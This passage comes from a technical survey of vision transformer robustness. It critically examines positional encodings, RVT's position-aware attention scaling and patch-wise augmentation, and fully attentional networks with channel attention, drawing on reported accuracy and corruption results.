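To separate the two causes, Mannes shuffled the patches of test images while leaving the positional encodings in place, so any similarity between neighbouring tokens had to come from their positions rather than their contents. The score fell to nearly zero in the networks without positional encodings, as it had to, since shuffling the input of such a network only reorders its token vectors. More informatively, it also fell to nearly zero in the networks trained on shuffled patches, which did have embeddings. With the three consistent encodings, much of the spatial structure reappeared, within the first few layers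 for learned and sinusoidal embeddings and more gradually for rotary ones.

The study then compared accuracy under heavy JPEG compression (quality 5) and Gaussian blur (standard deviation 2.5). It reports a fragility score, which is the share of its clean accuracy that the network loses. The figures are averages over four training runs. The accuracies under JPEG are calculated from the clean accuracy and the fragility score.

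| Encoding | Clean accuracy | Fragility, JPEG | Accuracy, JPEG | Fragility, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 64.1 | 0.43 | 36 | 0.18 |
| Sinusoidal | 65.7 | 0.44 | 37 | 0.21 |
| Rotary | 69.0 | 0.30 | 48 | 0.15 |
| None | 56.8 | 0.65 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Learned, shuffled training | 56.0 | 0.63 | 21 | 0.24 |

Under JPEG compression, the network trained on shuffled patches did almost as badly as the one without embeddings. The embeddings therefore help only if each one always refers to the same place, and the extra parameters alone are not enough. Under blur, the shuffled network fell between the two groups, so the embeddings may have had another small benefit, such as adding noise during training.

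Rotary embeddings lower fragility under JPEG by about 0.14 compared with learned embeddings, which lower it by 0.21 compared with none. Mannes treats the type of encoding as secondary, but the advantage of rotary embeddings is large, and chance can't explain it because the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.013. Mannes suggests that rotary embeddings preserve more information about position in later layers because they act in every layer. In RVT-Ti, however, repeating the embedding was not enough by itself to produce such a gain. When Mao and colleagues added learned embeddings in ten of its blocks instead of one, FGSM accuracy rose only from 34.1% to 34.8%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because RVT-Ti also gets information about position from its convolutions, and FGSM is an adversarial attack rather than compression.

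Mannes also multiplied the trained networks' positional embeddings by a factor α below 1. In the table, recovery is the rise in SSDC across the first block when the test patches are shuffled, and fragility is measured under JPEG compression.

| α | Learned: recovery | Learned: fragility | Sinusoidal: recovery | Sinusoidal: fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
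| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

With learned embeddings, fragility rose as the recovery shrank, then levelled off near 0.65, the value for a network trained without positions. Mannes takes this as evidence that tying features to positions helps make the network robust. The sinusoidal results, from a single run, fit this explanation less well. Fragility rose between α = 0.8 and α = 0.6 although the recovery stayed the same. At full strength, the two encodings also had nearly equal fragility despite very different recoveries. Mannes acknowledges that weakening the embeddings could raise fragility by itself, because it gives the network inputs it was not trained on.

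The evidence covers one network size, 100 classes and two kinds of degradation. Mannes makes no claim about adversarial attacks, and none of these networks was tested against them.

### A theoretical cost of trainable positions

He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a trainable positional encoding makes a transformer more vulnerable. They study the generalization gap, the difference between a model's average loss on new data and its loss on the training data. They bound this gap with the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the training inputs. A more flexible class can match these labels better, so it may also fit chance patterns in the training set.

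Their model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head that solves linear regression from examples. Each prompt contains t pairs (x, y) with y = μ · x, followed by a new x whose y the model has to predict. The vector μ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. If x has d entries and there are m training prompts, the complexity is at most of the order

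$$\underbrace{\frac{L_f\sqrt{rD}\,\sqrt{\log(t/r)}}{\sqrt{mt}}}_{\text{without positions}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{C_{PE}\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}}}_{\text{added by trainable positions}}$$

D is the number of weights in the input and attention matrices, L_f bounds how strongly the output depends on them, and r is a tolerance. C_PE bounds how much the encoding can change the model's effective regression weights. The first term shrinks as prompts get longer, but the second doesn't.

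The attacker may change the x values in a prompt by a total Euclidean length of ε. This multiplies the first term by

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{1-\sqrt{d/t}-\varepsilon/\sqrt{t}}$$

and raises the second to C_PE(√d + ε)/√m. A further factor, which also grows with ε, multiplies the whole bound. He and Xing conclude that positional encoding costs more under attack.

The argument does not fully support the conclusion. The second bound is the first plus a non-negative term, so it could never have been lower. Comparing two upper bounds also doesn't show which model has the larger gap in practice. The increase inside the second term can also be tiny. With d = 5 and ε = 0.02, the values in one of the paper's simulations, it is less than 1%.

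The simulations are better evidence. He and Xing trained on 309 prompts, tested on 9,991 new tasks and repeated each setting six times. The gap was larger with trainable positional embeddings at all ten prompt lengths they list. With 30 examples per prompt, it was 0.81 with trainable embeddings, 0.68 with no positional information and 0.66 with rotary encoding, which has no trainable parameters. The gap was also larger with trainable embeddings under a 40-step PGD attack with ε = 0.02.

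These findings are compatible with those of Mannes and Mao and colleagues. He and Xing note that the order of the examples doesn't affect the answer in their task. An encoding can therefore only add parameters that fit noise there, whereas position in an image carries information that the network needs. An encoding can also widen the generalization gap and still improve test accuracy, if it lowers the training loss by more than it widens the gap. The added term is also proportional to 1/√m, so with ImageNet-1k's roughly 1.3 million training images instead of 309 prompts, it would be about 64 times smaller if everything else stayed the same.

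Rotary embeddings had a small gap here and low fragility in Mannes's experiments, but their lack of trainable parameters can't be the main reason for their advantage on images. Sinusoidal embeddings have no trainable parameters either, and they were just as fragile under JPEG compression as learned ones.

### Perturbing the positions themselves

An ordinary attacker changes pixels and has no access to the positional embeddings. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdPE*, attacked them on purpose during pretraining. Their network learns without labels by reconstructing hidden patches, and it can often do so simply by copying from nearby ones. To prevent this, they let an adversary disturb the positions of the hidden patches while the network learns:

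$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|a\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(\{p_i + a\};\,\theta\big)$$

Here L is the reconstruction error and a is one perturbation shared by all hidden patches. *AdPE* updates a with projected gradient steps. A second version moves the patches' coordinates and recomputes the embeddings from them. *AdPE* applies both versions to absolute and relative encodings, and *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022), a survey, reports that moving the coordinates of relative encodings worked best.

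After fine-tuning, ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy was 0.8 points higher than with the standard version of this pretraining. Wang and colleagues also changed how the images were cropped, which accounts for part of that gain. They aimed to improve the features rather than resistance to attacks, and we can't infer from the accuracy gain whether a network trained on disturbed positions would withstand changes to the pixels.

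Mannes tested rotary networks only on compression and blur, and He and Xing's numerical comparison with rotary uses clean prompts, so neither shows whether rotary's advantage extends to adversarial robustness. Running AutoAttack on Mannes's networks with a small perturbation budget would test this. The jigsaw results and the FGSM losses in DeiT-Ti give some reason to expect that knowledge of layout also helps against adversarial attacks, but with rotary encodings, as with ordinary attention, an attacker can influence every logit through the content of queries and keys.

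## Position-aware attention scaling and patch-wise augmentation

Mao and colleagues tried to weaken this influence on the logits with position-aware attention scaling (PAAS), one of the two techniques in RVT*. The other, patch-wise augmentation, changes only the training images.

### A learned factor for each pair of patches

Ordinary attention divides every dot product of a query and a key by the same number, √d. PAAS also multiplies each one by a learned factor that depends on the two positions involved:

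$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(QK^\top \odot \frac{W_p}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

For N tokens, W_p is an N by N matrix whose entry in row i and column j scales the attention logit from token i to token j. The model learns these factors during training and then uses the same ones for every image.

PAAS also replaces the positional embedding. Shuffling the patches rearranges their dot products but not the scaling factors, so the network can distinguish the shuffled order from the original.

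Mao and colleagues describe W_p as a soft mask. If a position is rarely useful to a query, training can give that pair a small factor, which should reduce the effect of noise or an attack that raises the pair's logit.

The formula doesn't restrict the factors, so a factor above 1 would amplify a logit and a negative one would reverse its sign. RVT's model code, *robust_models.py*, prevents both by passing the learned matrix through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The code also gives each attention head its own matrix.

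With factors in that range, PAAS is closely related to the temperature scaling that Gu and colleagues used against adversarial patches. A factor of 0.5 halves the logit for one pair of tokens, while a temperature of 2 halves the logits for all pairs. If every factor were zero, all the logits would be zero and attention would average the tokens.

The code allocates the matrices without initializing them. If that memory happens to hold zeros, the sigmoid turns each one into 0.5, and training starts with attention smoothed at a temperature of 2. Some of PAAS's benefit could then come from smoothing alone. Training a network with a fixed temperature of 2 would test this.

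### Why a small factor is not a mask

Suppose a query has scaled logits of 2 and 0.5 for two tokens, and an attack changes its logit for a third token. The table shows the third token's percentage share of the attention with a PAAS factor of 0.1 and with an additive position bias of −2.7. The two have the same effect when the third logit is 3.

| Third logit | No change | Multiplied by 0.1 | Lowered by 2.7 |
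|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 69.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 23.1 | 99.4 |

When the attack has raised the token's logit to 3, the factor works as intended and cuts the token's share of attention from 69% to 13%. But when the logit is −2, the token already gets little attention, and the same factor raises its share from 1.5% to 8.3%. This happens because multiplying by a small number moves a logit towards zero from either side. A logit of zero still gives the token a positive weight, 10% in this example, so even a factor of zero would not remove it.

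An additive bias lowers the token's weight regardless of its content, and a large enough negative bias removes the token almost completely. However, an attacker can overcome the bias more easily than the factor. To regain a 69% share, the attacker must raise the original logit from 3 to 5.7 with the bias, but to 30 with the factor, so the factor limits how much weight an attacker can gain by raising the logit.

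The extra weight on ignored tokens also makes the output more sensitive to changes in their values. In the first row of the table, the factor makes the third token's weight 5.6 times larger, so a small change in its value vector changes the output 5.6 times as much. The factor also shrinks any change in the token's logit. To first order, the effect on the output through the token's logit falls by a little under half if the difference between the token's value and the output stays the same. PAAS could therefore make attention harder to capture but the network more sensitive to small perturbations that act mainly through the values.

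A patch has much more difficulty capturing attention at positions with small factors. In the earlier example with 196 equal logits, a rise of 5 gave one patch 43% of the attention. If the logits start at zero and that patch has a factor of 0.1, the same rise gives it only 0.8%. But the factors depend only on position, so a small factor also stops the query from attending to a useful object at that position. Training therefore has to leave some factors large, and a white-box attacker can read the matrices and place a patch where the factors are largest.

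PAAS may also make an ordinary attack look weaker than it should. The gradient through a logit shrinks by the same factor as the logit, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that this part of the gradient was already about 20 times smaller than the part through the values. Scaling the logits by 0.1 could make it about 200 times smaller. Attention-Fool, their attack on the logits before softmax, would be a better test of PAAS than FGSM or a few steps of PGD.

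### Parameters and image size

Each matrix for a 14 by 14 grid has 196² = 38,416 entries. RVT-Ti* uses PAAS in ten blocks with six heads each, which adds

$$10 \times 6 \times 38{,}416 = 2{,}304{,}960$$

parameters, or about 27% of the 8.6 million in RVT-Ti. In *robust_models.py*, the small and base versions use PAAS only in the first five of their twelve blocks. This adds 1.2 million parameters to RVT-S and 2.3 million to RVT-B. The extra computation is negligible, since the network only multiplies each logit by one more number.

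A relative encoding needs far fewer parameters than PAAS because every pair of patches with the same offset shares one number in each head. With 729 possible offsets, the 60 heads would need 43,740 parameters. PAAS doesn't share parameters between pairs, so it has to learn separately how much two neighbouring patches matter to each other in the top left corner and in the bottom right.

The matrices also tie the network to one image size. At 384 by 384 pixels, the grid has 576 patches, so each matrix would need 331,776 entries. The 60 matrices would then hold 19.9 million parameters, more than twice as many as RVT-Ti itself. Reusing the trained factors at that size would require interpolating them over both query and key positions. The code fixes the number of patches at 196 and does not include this interpolation.

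None of the RVT models in the code has a positional embedding, even without PAAS. The tiny and small versions can get positional information from the convolutions in their feed-forward layers. The base version uses ordinary linear layers there, so without PAAS its blocks treat the patches as an unordered set. The small and base versions keep a single grid throughout, so only the tiny version has the coarser final grid.

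If Mao and colleagues tested the same designs, RVT-B differs from DeiT-B much less than RVT-Ti differs from DeiT-Ti, which could help explain why RVT's advantage on corruptions almost disappears at the base size. PAAS would then also matter more in RVT-B* than in the smaller versions, but the published ablation covers only RVT-Ti.

### Separating the two techniques

PAAS helped little in that ablation. With PAAS in many blocks, RVT-Ti scored 35.3% under FGSM, compared with 34.8% for learned absolute embeddings in ten blocks. A gain of 0.5 points from one training run is too small to distinguish from chance, and PAAS added far more parameters than the embeddings did.

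Patch-wise augmentation had a much larger effect. Standard augmentation crops, flips or recolours a whole image, so all its patches change in the same way. After applying it, Mao and colleagues also alter patches independently of one another. They may crop a patch and resize it to its original size, flip it horizontally, or add Gaussian noise to it. The image keeps its label. They aim to vary how patches relate to one another, because attention compares patches and whole-image augmentation mostly preserves those relations.

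Different combinations of these patch changes all reached about 41 to 42% accuracy under FGSM, roughly 6 points above PAAS alone. The differences between them are too small to identify a best combination.

The training recipe for RVT-Ti* uses both techniques, so its results can't show what each one contributes. Even if the augmentation runs also used PAAS, the 0.5 points from PAAS on its own would explain little of their gain, unless PAAS works much better on augmented images. Higher clean accuracy also explains little of the gain. Among the released models, RVT-Ti scores 78.4% and RVT-Ti* 79.3%, which would add less than half a point under FGSM if the model kept the same share of its clean accuracy. The two techniques barely change clean accuracy at the larger sizes, raising it from 81.7% to 81.8% for the small model and from 83.4% to 83.6% for the base model.

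It isn't clear why random changes to patches should help against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise hardly protected a network for handwritten digits against FGSM, so the added noise alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. Cropping and flipping break up edges where patches meet, which may teach the network to rely less on exact matches between neighbouring patches. The augmentation might also change the gradients in a way that hinders a one-step attack more than a longer one. AutoAttack results for the same runs would help decide between these explanations.

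Qin and colleagues seem to have done the opposite. They broke up images by rotating every patch and trained the network not to give a confident answer. Both methods can work probably because they damage the image by different amounts, since random changes leave some patches intact. If each of the 196 patches had a one in ten chance of being flipped, about 20 would change and most of the object's outline would survive.

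Mao and colleagues also added PAAS and patch-wise augmentation to the small transformers DeiT-Ti, ConViT-Ti and PiT-Ti, which shrinks its token grid in stages. All three improved on clean images and under attack, so the benefit doesn't depend on RVT's other components. But each network received both techniques at once, so the experiment can't show that PAAS transfers, and the RVT-Ti results suggest that augmentation accounted for most of the improvement. PAAS would also enlarge these networks considerably. In DeiT-Ti, which has 12 blocks, three heads per block and 197 tokens, the PAAS matrices would add 1.4 million parameters, about a quarter of the network's size.

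RVT still lost more than 15% of accuracy on corrupted images, such as those with Gaussian noise. A later method, presented by Guo (2023) in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch*, constructs patch corruptions adversarially to disturb the network's features as much as possible. The network then learns to make its features for the corrupted image match those for the clean one. Guo reports more stable attention layers and better robustness on several sets of corrupted images and on ImageNet-A.

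### Stronger attacks and adversarial training

Mao and colleagues tested RVT* only with the weak attacks from their ablations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities besides accuracy, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Xu and colleagues measured 21.9% accuracy for RVT-B* using only one component of AutoAttack, so its accuracy under the full ensemble would be the same or lower.

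The RVT release also includes adversarially trained versions of DeiT-Ti and RVT-Ti. It lists their PGD accuracy but not the attack budget. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean | PGD | PGD retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 52.05 | 26.55 | 51.0 |
| RVT-Ti | 54.91 | 28.1 | 51.2 |

After adversarial training, RVT-Ti is 1.55 points more accurate than DeiT-Ti under PGD, but the two models retain almost the same share of their clean accuracy. RVT-Ti's lead under attack is therefore about what its higher clean accuracy would predict, and that higher accuracy may come partly from having 50% more parameters. After standard training, RVT-Ti retained 14.9% of its clean accuracy under PGD and DeiT-Ti retained 8.6%. Adversarial training seems to have removed most of RVT-Ti's advantage in retention, at least at this size and under this attack.

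This RVT-Ti is the plain version, so the comparison doesn't test PAAS. Patch-wise augmentation might not help here, since Debenedetti and colleagues found that heavy augmentation can hurt an adversarially trained transformer.

Cheng and colleagues may also have tested a version of RVT with adversarial training. On ImageNet, their own network scored 61.59% on clean images and 32.71% under attack, while a method listed only as "Mao et al." scored 60.46% and 24.23%. They cite two papers whose first author is named Mao, one on RVT and one on discrete image representations, and it isn't clear from the table which of them this is. If it is RVT, it kept 40% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 53% for their network, which would be further evidence that RVT loses its advantage with adversarial training.

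### Later changes to the attention step

A later paper, *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction* (2022), changes attention more thoroughly than PAAS does, by treating it as a problem of rebuilding the input from a small number of patterns. Its module, VARS, starts with a rough reconstruction and improves it over several steps, with a penalty that favours using few patterns. Noise that fits none of the patterns should drop out of the reconstruction. Standard self-attention is the special case that solves the problem approximately and without the penalty.

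VARS improved robustness on five benchmarks, and its implementation replaces self-attention in RVT's code. Unlike with PAAS, the content of each image determines what VARS suppresses, so it can respond to a corrupted patch wherever the patch appears. An attacker can therefore also influence what VARS suppresses by changing the pixels.

Randomness is another way to make attention harder to manipulate. *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer* (Gong, 2024) adds a random token to the input tokens and computes attention with a new operation called Local SoftMax. The random token changes during training so that the network learns to work with any such token. An attacker can't predict which token will be drawn but can average the gradient over many draws, so a convincing evaluation of such a defence has to include that attack.

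Although PAAS scales individual attention logits, RVT's attention can still concentrate on a few patches. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* describes token overfocusing in both RVT and DeiT, where nearly all tokens attend to the same few others, and those few are unstable when the image is corrupted. In the small and base versions of RVT*, PAAS covers only the first five blocks, so it can't directly prevent overfocusing in the later ones.

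The proposed remedy averages each token with its neighbours over an area whose size the network learns, so that more tokens take part in attention. It also adds a loss that is lower when different tokens attend to different places. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an RVT with both changes beat RVT-B* on corruptions but not under APGD-DLR. Spreading attention more widely therefore doesn't reliably protect a network from an attacker, even when it helps with corruptions.

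## Attention over channels: fully attentional networks

These designs all change how tokens attend to one another but leave channel mixing, the other half of the block, unchanged. A standard feed-forward layer applies the same weights to every image. Channel attention makes this step depend on the image too, by computing how much to weight each channel (feature). In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) introduced fully attentional networks (FANs), which combine token and channel attention. They also proposed a theory of why self-attention resists noise.

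### Squeeze-and-excitation

The simplest form of channel attention comes from CNNs. Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) averages each channel over all positions in the image, passes the averages through a small two-layer network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting number:

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\big(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1\bar{x})\big), \qquad x'_{ic} = s_c\,x_{ic}$$

Here x_ic is channel c at position i, and x̄ holds the averages of the C channels. W₁ reduces them to C/r numbers and W₂ expands them back to C, so the module has about 2C²/r weights. With the common reduction ratio r = 16, putting SE in every block of a ResNet-50 adds about 2.5 million parameters, a tenth of the network's size.

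A change in one patch can alter the factors s and so affect every position, but averaging dilutes the change. On a 14 by 14 grid, each position contributes only 1/196 of the average. Averaging also cancels most random noise, but it does not cancel an attacker's changes when they push every position in the same direction.

### Cross-covariance attention

El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *XCiT*, let channels attend to one another directly. They keep the queries, keys and values of ordinary attention but multiply the matrices in a different order:

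$$\text{XCA}(Q,K,V) = V\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat K^\top \hat Q}{\tau}\right)$$

With one token per row, ordinary attention computes QKᵀ, an N by N table that compares tokens, while channel attention computes K̂ᵀQ̂, a d by d table that compares channels. Each output feature of a token is therefore a weighted average of that token's own value features. The hats mean that the layer first scales each column of Q and K to length 1, where a column holds one channel's entries for all N tokens. This keeps the table's entries between −1 and 1, and a learned temperature τ sets how sharply softmax separates them.

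The computation grows as Nd²/h for N tokens, d features and h heads, compared with N²d for ordinary attention. With 384 features and eight heads, it is about 4 times less for 196 tokens and 48 times less for the 2,304 tokens of a 384-pixel image cut into 8-pixel patches. El-Nouby and colleagues wanted this reduction so they could process large images.

The channel table carries information between tokens only indirectly, so each XCiT block also has two depthwise convolutions that mix neighbouring tokens. In the last layers, a class token collects information from the patches through ordinary attention.

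The weights in this softmax belong to channels, so no single token can take most of the weight, but one token can still distort the table. Suppose a key channel and a query channel each have 196 values of size 1, one per token, and are uncorrelated, so their entry in the table is about 0. If an attacker raises one token's value to 14 in both channels, the table entry rises to 196/391, or about 0.5, and the altered table applies to every token. The scaling limits the damage because no logit can exceed 1/τ. This limit may contribute to XCiT's good results after adversarial training, although its convolutions could also explain them.

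### The FAN block

A FAN block keeps ordinary token attention and adds channel attention to the feed-forward half. In the version that Zhou and colleagues call channel attention (CA), a table of channel weights multiplies the feed-forward network's output:

$$\text{CA}(Z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W'_Q Z)(W'_K Z)^\top}{\sqrt n}\right)\text{MLP}(Z)$$

Z has one row for each of the D channels and one column for each of the n tokens, so the table comparing channels is D by D. Channels that vary together across the image match closely and contribute to each other's output. Zhou and colleagues expect a channel to lose influence if it correlates with no other, perhaps because it carries noise.

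The table becomes expensive in networks that shrink their token grid and add channels. In the last stage of Swin-T, which has 49 tokens and 768 channels, a token table has 2,401 entries and a channel table 589,824. Zhou and colleagues also object that softmax makes channels compete, so that most of them end up with very small weights. Their efficient channel attention (ECA) avoids both problems:

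$$\text{ECA}(Z) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{(W'_Q\,\sigma(Z))\,\sigma(\bar Z)^\top}{\sqrt n}\right)\odot \text{MLP}(Z)$$

Z̄ contains one number per token, the average over that token's channels. The function σ is a softmax over the tokens, which turns each channel into a map of weights that sum to one. ECA compares each channel's map with the average map to get a single factor for that channel. SE also produces one factor per channel, but it doesn't account for where in the image the channel is active.

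Under this formula, the factors can hardly vary unless W′_Q is large. The product of two maps that each sum to one lies between 0 and 1, and dividing it by √196 gives at most 0.071. If W′_Q were the identity matrix, every factor would lie between 0.500 and 0.518, so ECA would roughly halve every channel and suppress none. Training can enlarge W′_Q, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how widely the factors vary in a trained network.

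### Self-attention as an information bottleneck

Zhou and colleagues justify the design with the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. It seeks a representation Z of a noisy input X that discards as much of X as possible while keeping what helps to predict the clean signal X′:

$$\min_{q(z|x)}\; I(X,Z) - \beta\, I(Z,X')$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another, and β balances the two aims. Solutions tend to group similar inputs and represent each group by its centre, which removes differences within the group, including noise.

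Proposition 2.1 in their paper states that, "under mild assumptions", one step of an iterative algorithm for this objective moves the centre of cluster c to

$$z_c = g_c\sum_i w_{ci}\,x_i, \qquad w_{ci} = \frac{e^{2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i}}{\sum_k e^{2\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i}}, \qquad g_c = \frac{\log(n_c/n)}{n\det\Sigma}$$

Here x_i is one of the n tokens, μ_c is the previous centre, n_c is the number of tokens in the cluster, and Σ is a covariance matrix. Zhou and colleagues write the step as softmax(QᵀK/d)Vᵀ with d = 1/2, where the queries are Σ⁻¹x_i, the keys are the centres, and the values are the tokens multiplied by g_c. They interpret a stack of attention layers as repetitions of this step.

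The proof treats noise removal as soft clustering. It assumes that every token is equally likely and has a small cloud of Gaussian noise around it, and it approximates each cluster by a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm assigns tokens to clusters according to how well these distributions match, then moves each centre to the weighted mean of the tokens. If the noise is small enough, the match depends on a squared distance:

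$$(\mu_c-x_i)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c-x_i) = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i + x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i$$

The last term is the same for every cluster, so it cancels in the normalisation. The proof also removes the first term by assuming that all clusters share one covariance matrix and that μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c = 1 for each. Only the dot product remains, inside an exponential as in softmax.

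However, the clustering step and ordinary attention normalise their weights in different directions. In the clustering step, each token's weights add up to one over the clusters. In ordinary attention, each query's weights add up to one over the tokens, so a single token can take nearly all the weight in every output at once. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack exploits this possibility, which the clustering step rules out. The matrix form omits a transpose, which hides the difference.

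The factor log(n_c/n) is also suspicious. It is negative for any cluster with fewer than n tokens, which would reverse the sign of the output. The usual form of the algorithm uses n_c/n instead, so the logarithm is probably a mistake.

Even a corrected proof would not show that attention is robust to adversarial attacks. The proof assumes random noise of the same small size around every token, whereas an attacker chooses each change to mislead the network. The attacker can also move the cluster centres, because these are the keys, which the network computes from the same tokens. The proposition describes the form of the update, which is the same in robust and fragile transformers, and does not bound how far a change in the input can move the output.

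### Eigenvalues and noise decay

To look for grouping in real networks, Zhou and colleagues computed the dot product of every pair of token vectors and arranged the results in a matrix. The number of large eigenvalues of this matrix estimates the number of clusters. They also fed Gaussian noise into the networks and measured its size after each block.

In ViT-S, the number of large eigenvalues and the size of the noise both fell sharply over the middle blocks, and the pattern was clearer in FAN-S. ResNet-50 reduced the noise mainly where it lowered the resolution, and reduced it less overall. Zhou and colleagues conclude that grouping and robustness develop together. In their pictures, the clusters also follow the outlines of objects.

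Plain averaging would produce the same two measurements. If a layer replaced all 196 tokens with their mean, independent noise would shrink by a factor of 14 and the matrix would have a single non-zero eigenvalue. But the layer's weights would be fixed, and it would not have found any objects. The eigenvalues and the noise could therefore both fall because attention smooths the tokens, whether or not it groups them by content.

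Zhou and colleagues also use the theory to motivate channel attention. They regard each attention head as a separate bottleneck, so the network needs to combine the heads well, and they expect reweighting the channels to do this better than a fixed feed-forward layer. In their tests, more heads improved robustness but left fewer channels per head, which reduced clean accuracy. They found the best balance at 32 channels per head, although the FANs they list have 48 or 56.

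### Corruption results

Zhou and colleagues first improved a ResNet-50 to make the comparison with a transformer fairer. The table shows how each step affected ImageNet-C results, with retention calculated from the two accuracy columns.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C accuracy | Retention | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 38.8 | 51.1 | 76.7 |
| + DeiT training recipe | 79.0 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
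| + squeeze-and-excitation | 79.8 | 50.1 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| + strided convolution | 80.2 | 52.1 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| ViT-S, DeiT recipe, 12 blocks | 79.9 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 56.2 |

The paper reports 46% retention for the network trained with the DeiT recipe, but 43.9 / 79.0 is 56%. The recipe therefore improved retention rather than reducing it, as the printed figure would imply.

SE appears to reduce mCE by 6.6, about as much as the recipe does, but other results suggest a smaller gain. The paper's main comparison lists a ResNet-50 with 79% clean accuracy and 50.6% on ImageNet-C, slightly above the network with SE. If that ResNet-50 has only the new recipe, SE added almost nothing. Mao and colleagues' RVT tests also included a ResNet-50 with 79.0% clean accuracy and an mCE of 65.5. Compared with that model, SE would reduce mCE by only 2.4.

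ViT-S still beats the improved ResNet-50 by 5.4 mCE at almost the same clean accuracy. Training can't easily explain this gap, but the networks differ in much more than self-attention. ConvNeXt-T, a CNN without self-attention, has an mCE of 54.8, which is lower than ViT-S's. But it is also larger (29 million parameters against 22 million) and has higher clean accuracy, and its retention is about the same (72.0% against 72.7% for DeiT-S).

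Zhou and colleagues tested three channel modules in a FAN based on ViT-S, and added FAN blocks to Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T. In ConvNeXt-T, they kept convolution in the first two stages and used FAN blocks in the later stages.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.9 | 58.1 | 56.2 |
| FAN-S with channel attention (CA) | 81.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| FAN-S with squeeze-and-excitation | 81.2 | 62.0 | 50.0 |
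| FAN-S with ECA | 82.5 | 64.6 | 47.7 |
| Swin-T | 81.4 | 55.4 | 59.6 |
| Swin-T with FAN blocks | – | 59.4 | 54.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 59.1 | 54.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T with FAN blocks | 82.5 | 60.8 | 53.1 |

FAN blocks improved all three networks, but ConvNeXt improved by far the least. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Swin benefits because its local windows otherwise prevent grouping across the image. This explanation is consistent with DeiT-Ti's worse corruption scores when it uses local windows.

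SE matched the full channel table on accuracy, had a better mCE, and used about half the memory (126 MB against 235 MB). The benefit therefore doesn't depend on comparing every pair of channels, even though that comparison is the part most like self-attention.

FAN-S has 28.3 million parameters, 29% more than ViT-S, but size explains only a small part of its lead. DeiT-B is four times as large as DeiT-S, and its ImageNet-C accuracy is 62.7%, compared with 58.1% for DeiT-S. Interpolating between the two suggests that the extra parameters in FAN-S add about 0.8 points, while CA added 3.6. FAN-S with ECA also beats DeiT-B, with less than a third of the parameters.

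Other changes are harder to rule out. Zhou and colleagues gave their image classifiers two extra attention blocks for the class token. They also put a depthwise convolution in the feed-forward layers when comparing FANs with other published networks. ECA's clean accuracy and mCE in the table are identical to FAN-S's in one of these comparisons, so the ECA version probably includes the convolution. If the CA and SE versions don't, part of ECA's advantage comes from local mixing, which by itself lowered DeiT-Ti's mCE by 6.1 in the RVT experiments.

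XCiT-S12 has 26.3 million parameters and mixes patches with channel attention and convolution instead of token attention. Its mCE is 51.5, compared with 51.4 for FAN-S with CA, which attends over both tokens and channels. The two networks were trained differently, but their similar scores don't suggest that grouping through token attention is essential.

FAN's lead over RVT is also smaller than Zhou and colleagues report. They list an mCE of 51.4 for RVT-S*, 3.7 worse than FAN-S with ECA. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, a toolkit for training and testing robust networks, measured 49.4 for the released RVT-S* and 48.2 for a version they trained themselves. Those scores would reduce FAN's lead to 1.7 and 0.5, respectively. RVT-S* also has about 5 million fewer parameters.

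FANs also did well on corrupted images in other tasks. When labelling every pixel in corrupted street scenes, the small hybrid FAN scored 66.4%, against 59.6% for SegFormer-B2, a transformer of similar size. In object detection on corrupted images, it reached an mAP of 35.5, against 29.3 for Swin-T.

### Attention modules in ResNets

If attention itself improves robustness, adding it to a CNN should help. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared a plain ResNet-50 with seven CNNs that use some form of attention over channels, positions or both. Most of the seven did better. ResNet-50 scored 2.1% on ImageNet-A and 25.3% on ImageNet-R, while a 21-million-parameter ResNet with gather-excite blocks, which rescale features using their wider surroundings, scored 5.0% and 29.3%.

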